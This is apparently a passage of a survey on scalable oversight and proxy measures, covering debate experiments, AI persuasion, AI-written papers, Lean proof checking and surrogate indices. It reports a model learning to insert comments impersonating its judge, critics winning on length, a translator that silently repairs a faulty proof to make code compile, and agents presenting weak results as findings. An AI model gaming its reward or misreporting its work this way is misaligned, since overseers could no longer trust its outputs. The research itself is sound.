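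Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a single consultant. The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. Of the 92 judges in the debate group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy after the debate is roughly 47 to 68 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group also started unusually low, and judges who were guessing would tend to do better the second time by luck. After the interventions, the debate group was 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

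Pooling the judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Confidence was also informative for individual judgements. Those made with at least 85 per cent confidence after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only about 28 per cent of the total.

The results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that change could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The stronger AI judges do not represent an ignorant overseer well here, because they knew most of the answers before the debate began. The researchers therefore also instructed judges to hold true or false beliefs. Debate seems to have reinforced whatever Claude Sonnet 4 already believed. Its accuracy fell from 13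 to 8 per cent after the debate when it had been given false beliefs, and rose from 91 to 93 per cent when it had been given true ones.

Discussion among AI judges could also favour the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Copies of one model, like the separately written versions of flight software, are probably not independent checks.

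### Training a model against a weaker judge

Most of these experiments test whether a judge can assess a fixed set of answers. Judging is harder during training, because the model keeps changing in whatever direction wins the judge's approval. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. They trained directly on the correct answers in one comparison run and otherwise used them only for measurement.

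With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. Such comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which got a high reward when the solver got a low one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap, calculated as (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6).

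That figure is not comparable with the PGR in weak-to-strong training, because its baseline is the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone. Flash Lite itself solved 66.7 per cent of the problems, and from that baseline the ordinary method recovers about 56 per cent of the gap and debate about 76 per cent. The researchers consider the stability more important than the two-point improvement, with good reason. In the first experiment, a developer without correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop.

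Debate had its own form of over-optimisation. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

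A critic that can identify the correct verdict can still struggle to persuade the judge of it. When the researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The same model learned quickly when they rewarded it directly for telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge.

### As the gap between judge and system grows

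Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and borrow the Elo ratings of chess. If the overseer has rating *E*₁ and the system has rating *E*₂, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent therefore wins one game in 11. A model can have different ratings as a judge and as a debater, and neither necessarily rises with its general ability. On one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at winning debates. This is good news for oversight if it holds for stronger models. On another set, neither rating changed much with ability.

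Developers might also cross a large gap in ability in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of five stages works 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of stages for each case, debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time across a 400-point gap in general ability. A judge who picked one of two answers at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. The estimated success rate is lower when the system is stronger.

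Other experiments suggest that supervision is harder when the gap between supervisor and model is larger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner when the judge was deliberately weakened, although adding a rebuttal by the solver made up for much of the weakness. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, deriving limits on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration. It also warns that training the student too long makes it copy the teacher's mistakes.

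The best form of help may also change with the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format did 6.3 per cent better with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse with two stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between opposing arguments, but they would also have less protection if both models agreed on something false.

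The critic must therefore know more than the judge to be useful, but the judge must still be able to check the critic's claims. A single measure of the gap in ability between them can't show whether both conditions hold. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the judges furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 on benchmark scores were the humans and the small open models. The humans became more accurate after debate, but the small models became less accurate when they were given no instructions about what to believe.

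### How easily people can be swayed

Debate relies on judges being more receptive to true arguments than to false ones. A large set of persuasion experiments gives some reason to doubt this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and measured how far their agreement with a British policy proposal moved. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

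The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely detect falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. These listeners' ratings of the AI's truthfulness would therefore be a nearly useless proxy for its accuracy.

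The experiment resembles consultancy more than debate, because nobody answered the AI's claims. The participants also gave opinions on policy questions, which may have no correct answer, and had no reward for finding errors. A judge with time, sources and an opposing critic might do much better.

One result suggests that limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies could be a practical safeguard. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This fits what happened when Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's words. Such limits reduce the advantage of volume, but they don't make false claims easier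 to recognise.

The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less when a judge's verdict serves as a training reward, because the reward has taken effect long before the judge changes their mind.

### Authors who already knew the problem

Some open-ended work has expert judges who know much more about it than an ordinary reviewer does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing time to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference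 submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The authors gave the two AI-written papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents managed all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and stuck with unpromising approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had a similar result.

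The researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell whether a paper made progress or only appeared to. Their own findings were not yet public, so the agents could not look them up. Blind peer review is a much weaker check. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that were accepted.

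Judges with privileged knowledge may be biased, however. Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of tackling the question. A stronger design would mix in papers on the same question by other human researchers and hide who wrote which. The team argues that the papers were bad enough for bias to matter little. Automated reviews support this view, since the agents sought dozens of them on their drafts and none recommended acceptance. These reviews also raised many of the problems that the team later found.

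Weaker judges would therefore have reached the same verdict in this case. The harder test will come when an agent writes a paper that ordinary reviewers admire and only the original authors can recognise as wrong. Such authors are also scarce, because each evaluation needs people who have already done the research.

### From questions with answers to questions without

None of these experiments could check a method on questions that nobody can answer. The argument for extrapolating to such questions is that a judge who doesn't know the answer is in the same position whether or not somebody else knows it. If debate works by helping the judge notice a flaw, it should work just as well when no researcher knows the solution.

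But questions with known answers may be easier to judge in other ways, because somebody has already found a way to settle them. An error in a mathematical solution, for example, is in a particular line that a critic can point to. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find plausible but unsound reasoning much harder to recognise in matters of value, or where what counts as correct is ambiguous. Formal proof checking needs no human judge, but it works only for claims that someone can state in a formal language.

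Researchers also use the known answers to develop their methods. Kenton and colleagues tried two other plausible ways to stop the judge being exploited. One showed the judge two solutions side by side, and the other made the model set out its reasoning in numbered steps. Both did worse than the ordinary method, but the team knew this only because it could measure accuracy. A developer working on unanswerable questions would have to choose a method by testing it on answerable ones and hope it was still the right choice. A capable system might also recognise which questions its developers could check, and argue honestly only on those.

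The best available evidence comes from testing whether methods that work on one set of questions with known answers also work on another. The results have been uneven, for example when weak-to-strong methods were moved from chat to code and then to a commercial model. If a method can fail when moved from one checkable task to another, its success on checkable tasks is weak evidence that it will work on uncheckable ones.

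Researchers could make these transfer tests more demanding by settling every choice about the method on easy questions, then scoring it once on much harder questions whose answers they had kept sealed. Repeating this with progressively harder questions would show whether accuracy fell as the questions moved further beyond the judges' ability. A steady decline would be a good reason to distrust the method on questions harder than those tested. Steady accuracy would be more reassuring than any result from the present experiments, though trusting the method on unanswerable questions would still require them to resemble the hardest answerable ones.

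## Machine-written mathematics: proof checking in place of human judgement

Debate still relies on a judge who can be fooled. In mathematics, a computer program can check a proof instead, if the proof is detailed enough. This has become important because AI systems now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. An expert who refereed one manuscript a week, a quick pace for research mathematics, would need about 14 years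 to get through the collection.

A trial comparing two versions of such a model could assign problems to them at random, but someone would still have to mark the proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness at research level is hard to establish without expert review.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics as code. OpenAI used Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving software correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

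The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and then supplies a proof, which Lean expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The tools that find the proof can be large and unreliable, because the kernel normally rejects proofs that contain their mistakes. A reader has to trust the kernel but not the author, and should also confirm that the proof adds no axioms and never uses the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap.

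The kernel's result can serve directly as a training reward. A model receives a formal statement and writes a proof, which earns 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if not, and training reinforces whatever led to the accepted proofs. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early prover that learned to solve difficult school competition problems in Lean. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, comments impersonating the judge fooled the AI judge, but they would not work here because Lean ignores comments. A model might still find a bug in the kernel, so it is sensible to re-check accepted proofs with a second, independently written kernel.

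The reward is uninformative when a model nearly always fails. If the model can prove a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98 per cent chance that all the attempts in a batch of 16 will fail, which leaves training nothing to reinforce. At a success rate of one in ten, that chance falls to 19 per cent. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can sometimes solve, and someone has to translate each one into a formal statement.

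### A provable statement with the wrong meaning

The kernel establishes that a proof supports its formal statement. It cannot establish that the statement means what its author intended. In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* from 2 upwards, 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A careless translation into Lean would be:

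```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

The symbol ℕ makes all four variables natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. This means 4/*n* is 0 for any *n* above 4. Since 1/2 is also 0, setting *x*, *y* and *z* to 2 gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For the remaining cases, 1, 1 and 2 work when *n* is 2, and 1, 2 and 2 work when *n* is 3 or 4. The kernel would rightly accept this proof, but it proves nothing about the conjecture. Writing the equation in rational numbers restores the intended meaning and makes the problem difficult again.

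Formal statements do need correcting in practice. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a version of the formal mathematics benchmark miniF2F "with corrections to formalizations".

A low error rate among formal statements can also become a high error rate among proofs, because statements that are trivial by mistake are the easiest to prove. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 statements are trivial by mistake, and that a model proves all of those and a tenth of the other 970. Of its 127 proofs, 24 per cent will be for statements that nobody intended. If the other 970 are harder and the model proves only 2 per cent of them, that share rises to 61 per cent. Training on the proof checker's verdicts would then reward the model for finding faulty statements, even though every verdict was correct. One remedy is to have people read the statements that the model has proved, which are far fewer than the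 ones it attempted.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematicians have examined one formalised result especially closely. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling the question. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

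The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth external force applied to it. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows such a force in the versions that ask for a breakdown, so the theorem answers the official question. But it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an external force, so it is narrower than a headline about solving Navier–Stokes suggests. Checking the proof would not reveal that difference to someone who had read only the headline.

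The Lean proof also differs from the written proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof has a different bound, reached by a different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* does not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

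Bastounis and colleagues show how such a mismatch can arise with a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. They then asked it to write the same argument in Lean, in code that would compile. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as a check of the original proof would have wrongly concluded that it was valid.

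Compiling is a proxy for faithful translation, but a translator can get code to compile by repairing or replacing the argument without saying so. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative bound, because Lean has checked only the weaker one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it does not rule out a careful reader checking the translation of a particular one.

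### What people still have to read

Mathematicians who want only to know whether a theorem is true can skip the proof, but they must still read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which takes more work for some theorems than for others. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The written proof was 1,147 pages long and the Lean code about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the formalisation matched the problem, but did not claim to understand the written proof fully. They published the code, so other experts can repeat the check, although the written proof was still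 private then.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is much shorter to state. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, but conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Reports differ on how far outsiders had checked the claim. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, published on 22 November, reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published on 25 November, reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. The first report may refer to a check of the proof's steps, and the second to a check of what the formal statement means. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per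 cent certain that the proof was correct.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed that day to have shown that a fluid can break down without an external force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released as of 25 November.

### The October manuscripts since their release

Most of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no formal proof. About 42 per cent had been formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In August OpenAI had released only ten results and had taken responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It described the October manuscripts as raw research data.

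A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company credits an internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

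Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4 per cent, but this includes only the serious errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI could estimate the error rate by recording how often a written proof needed repair when someone formalised it. The estimate might be too low for the remaining manuscripts if the easiest proofs were formalised in Lean first. Sending a random sample of the remainder to referees would avoid that bias.

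Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Those failures matter for the unformalised results, because the more wrong proofs a model writes, the more of them will get past an imperfect reviewer by luck. They cast no doubt on a proof that the kernel has accepted, which is equally valid whether it came from one attempt or 4,000.

A correct proof can still be of little value. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one that was formally verified, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away, a colleague writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results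 left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

The kernel also doesn't test whether a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how OpenAI researchers announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had only found solutions that other people had already published. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the October problems itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A system that chose its own problems and earned a reward for every accepted proof could raise its score by choosing easy or pointless problems.

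### Other outcomes that a program can check

The same method applies wherever someone can define success exactly and deduce whether a piece of work achieves it. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (an agreement that runs as a program) limits liability to a set amount. He expects such problems to be easier than formalising research mathematics.

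A proof about software covers every input that its specification allows, including those too rare to appear in any test. Flight software can therefore be verified without the billions of hours of failure-free running that testing would need, but only for the property proved, and only if the hardware and the specification are sound. A specification, like the statement of a theorem, can fail to express what its writer intended. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

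Effects on people do not follow from definitions in this way. Nobody could have deduced the excess deaths in CAST from what doctors knew about heart rhythm, and the investigators found them only by counting deaths. Researchers could prove that a drug prolongs life in a mathematical model of a patient, but they would still need observations to show that real patients respond as the model predicts. Similarly, engineers could prove that the software around a medical assistant blocks every dose above a set limit, but they would need a trial to find out whether patients live longer with that limit.

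## Job training and product tests: predicting long-run effects from short-run ones

Some outcomes are easy to count but arrive too late to guide a decision. A government can randomise a job-training programme and record who is in work ten years later, but it has to decide whether to keep funding the programme long before then. The surrogate index estimates the long-run effect from early results. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a Californian programme whose long-run results were already available.

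Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. In Riverside County, where staff urged people to take any job they could get, the trial had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. The programme raised the employment rate there by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, but by 6.4 points over the full nine years of data. An official who assumed that the early effect would last would have overestimated its average effect on employment over the nine years by more than 80 per cent.

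### How the index works

The method needs two sets of data. One is the new trial, which records who received the treatment and how they did at first. The other is an older set of records, which shows how people did at first and in the long run but need not say what treatment they received. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the older records, learn to predict the long-run outcome *Y* from the early results *S* and background characteristics *X*. The prediction, μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], is the surrogate index.
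2. Apply the prediction to everyone in both arms of the new trial.
3. Subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's:

estimated long-run effect = mean of μ(*S*, *X*) in the treatment group − mean of μ(*S*, *X*) in the control group.

Suppose that in the older records, people who were in work after 18 months spent 50 per cent of the following years in work, and everyone else spent 20 per cent. In a new trial, 40 per cent of the treatment group and 30 per cent of the control group are in work after 18 months. The index predicts a long-run employment rate of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 per cent for the treatment group and 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29 per cent for the control group. The predicted long-run effect is 3 points, smaller than the early effect of 10, because many people who have a job at 18 months later lose it, and many who don't have one later find one.

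This is correct under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that only chance and recorded background characteristics determined who got the treatment, which randomisation guarantees. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition from medicine that once we know someone's early results and background, knowing whether they got the treatment does not improve the forecast of their long-run outcome. The third, comparability, is that the same early results lead to the same long-run outcome in the new trial as in the older records.

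Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the long-run outcome in a way the early results don't capture. In the example, suppose the programme gets people into work quickly by steering them away from college courses, and that this lowers participants' later employment rate by 4 points, whether or not they had a job at 18 months. The treatment group's true rate is then 28 per cent, so the programme reduces employment by 1 point, but the index still predicts a gain of 3. The two datasets would not reveal the mistake, because neither records both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

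Adding more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. If the programme's staff had also recorded who was enrolled in a course, the index could have included the lost education.

### GAIN after nine years

To test the method, Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the new trial and hid its long-run results. For the older records, they used 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, leaving out who had been in the programme. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter. The table compares the index with the average effect up to that point, in percentage points. The true nine-year effect was 6.4 percentage points.

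| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Index estimate | Standard error of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the effect measured over nine years. It was about as accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249. The average of the effects observed so far needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the true effect.

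However, the team could pick out six quarters only because it already knew the long-run effect. An official following the estimates as they came in would have seen them climb from 1.1 to 6.1 points with no sign of where they would stop. The standard errors would not have helped, because they measure sampling noise and don't account for the risk that the assumptions are false. After one quarter, the index gave a narrow 95 per cent interval, roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points, that missed the long-run effect.

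Because the full results existed, Athey and colleagues could test those assumptions. Among people with the same background and the same first-quarter results, the programme still appeared to raise long-run employment by 5.2 points, so one quarter of data clearly missed most of its effect. With six quarters of data, the remaining effect was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reanalyses the GAIN data and also finds that errors shrink as the index includes more quarters.

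Comparability failed the test, because with six quarters of data, people in Riverside had long-run employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The estimated treatment effect was still accurate, probably because the gap lowered the outcome equally in both arms and cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other. It would not have cancelled out if an early job had raised expected long-run employment by less in Riverside than elsewhere, since more people in the treatment group had early jobs.

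Athey and colleagues calculate that, without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are consistent with a long-run effect anywhere between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. Narrowing that range requires a limit on how much the treatment can affect long-run employment through routes that the six quarters of data don't capture. In the numerical example, if those routes could change long-run employment by at most 2 points in either direction, the true effect would lie between 1 and 5 points. The limit has to come from knowledge of the programme, because the data don't provide it.

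### Nine development trials

GAIN is one programme, and the older records came from other sites of the same programme. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine randomised trials in developing countries with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. For each trial, the team hid the long-run outcome, used the control group to learn to predict that outcome from short-run ones, and compared the index's estimate of the long-run effect with the trial's own estimate.

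The index underestimated the effect on average in all ten versions of the method that the team tried. With the team's preferred way of choosing early measures, the average error was −0.05 standard deviations of the outcome and the average true effect was 0.105, so the average estimate was little more than half the true effect. The conditions were favourable, because the control group came from the same population as the people whose outcomes the index had to predict. Using records from another place or decade would probably have produced larger errors.

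One explanation is that the early surveys did not measure some of the ways the treatments worked. If deworming helps children through both schooling and social skills, but the survey records only schooling, the index leaves out part of the benefit. The index underestimates the long-run effect when the omitted routes work in the same direction as the recorded ones, as they often will when a programme is generally good for people.

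Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction model, because its forecasts for individuals varied much less than their real outcomes. That alone would not bias the result. In the job-training example, the estimated effect is correct even though the forecasts are all either 20 or 50 per cent and real people would range from 0 to 100. Noise in the early measures is a more likely cause. If half of the variation in a test score is luck, later earnings rise only half as steeply with the score as with the underlying skill. When a treatment improves the skill, the method then estimates only half of its effect on earnings.

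The team suggests treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. Relying on that for any one programme would be a mistake, since the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09. If they follow a normal distribution, nearly three in ten estimates are too high. The lower bound would also fail for a harmful treatment if the index misses part of the harm, as it misses part of the benefit of helpful treatments.

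The correlation between individuals' predicted and actual long-run outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92 across the indices of early measures, but indices with higher correlations were not detectably more accurate about treatment effects. Tumour shrinkage had the same weakness as a surrogate for survival.

Bernard and colleagues expected the error to grow with the time between the early measures and the outcome. Their estimates suggested that it did, but were inconclusive. Researchers tend to run long follow-ups when they expect an effect to last, so the sample may make long-range prediction look easier than it is.

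A single trial of cash payments to Colombian school students shows more clearly how accuracy depends on how far ahead the index predicts. In an earlier talk on the trial, Bernard reported that the index worked well over four to five years but poorly at around ten. The long-run outcomes, measured 12 years after the payments began, were whether students enrolled in and graduated from higher education. Early measures of school attendance, repeated years and school graduation gave estimates far from the true effects. The estimates became accurate only when he included enrolment in higher education by the eighth year, which is nearly the same as the outcome.

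### Product tests at Netflix and other firms

Technology companies can check the method far more often than governments can, because they run many more randomised tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used data from 1,098 test arms at Netflix to predict effects at day 63 from the same outcome measured over the first 14 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day data about 95 per cent of the time.

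That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes to a mature product have little effect. For decisions to launch a change, the paper reports 79 and 65 per cent. *PROXIMA* (2026) interprets the 79 per cent as precision, the share of launches recommended by the index that the 63-day results would also support. It interprets the 65 per cent as recall, the share of launches supported by the 63-day results that the index also recommends.

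Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arms should launch based on their 63-day results. An index with those two rates would find 65 of them, miss 35 and wrongly launch about 17 others. With about 52 errors in total, it would agree with the 63-day results on about 95 per cent of arms, compared with 90 per cent for a rule that never launched anything.

Netflix has also compared proxies by the decisions they lead to. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) ask how much the company's main outcome would have improved if a given rule had decided every past test. Adding up the winning versions' measured gains exaggerates the improvement, because versions can win partly by luck. If two versions are identical and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the apparent winner will look, on average, 0.56 points better than it is. This bias is called the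 winner's curse, and adding more tests doesn't remove it.

Chou and colleagues avoid it by splitting the users in each test. They use one part to choose the winner and the other to measure its effect, so luck in the first part doesn't inflate the measured effect. Across 123 past tests, they estimated that a new rule would raise the total gain by 33 per cent, and Netflix adopted it. Like trial-level surrogacy, this approach judges a proxy across many changes, but it gives more weight to the decisions that matter most.

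These tests have measured outcomes to compare with, and the changes they test resemble earlier ones. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, lists situations in which early measurements of an outcome may predict its later values poorly. These include infrequent purchases, such as travel bookings, changes that raise revenue now but reduce engagement, new products, and radical changes to existing products.

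### Hidden causes and omitted routes

The index can also be too high. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service whose subscribers differ in how much free time they have. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. Free time is therefore a confounder that makes viewing look more valuable than it is.

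Suppose each extra weekly hour of viewing is associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of renewing, but free time accounts for 1.5 of those points. A new feature that adds two weekly hours of viewing will raise renewals by 1 point, while the index predicts 4. Surrogacy fails even though the feature affects renewals only through viewing.

Bibaut and colleagues solve this by learning from past experiments instead of differences between users. Those experiments assigned users to groups at random, so free time was the same on average in every group. If changes that raised viewing by an hour also raised renewals by half a point, then half a point is the figure to use for each extra hour. However, most product changes have tiny effects, and chance differences between groups affect both viewing and renewals. The method therefore measures viewing in one part of each group and renewals in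 another, so that the chance errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

Their method can also allow for a route that bypasses viewing, if another early measure tracks that route closely enough. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the original method to settings with unobserved confounders. These approaches replace the surrogacy assumption with weaker ones, but they still need early measurements that carry information about the unobserved factors.

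*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) finds a clear violation of surrogacy in real experimental data and instead estimates long-term effects from a pool of experiments. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes effects that bypass the surrogate as common in practice, and finds that such a violation can be too small to detect statistically in the available data.

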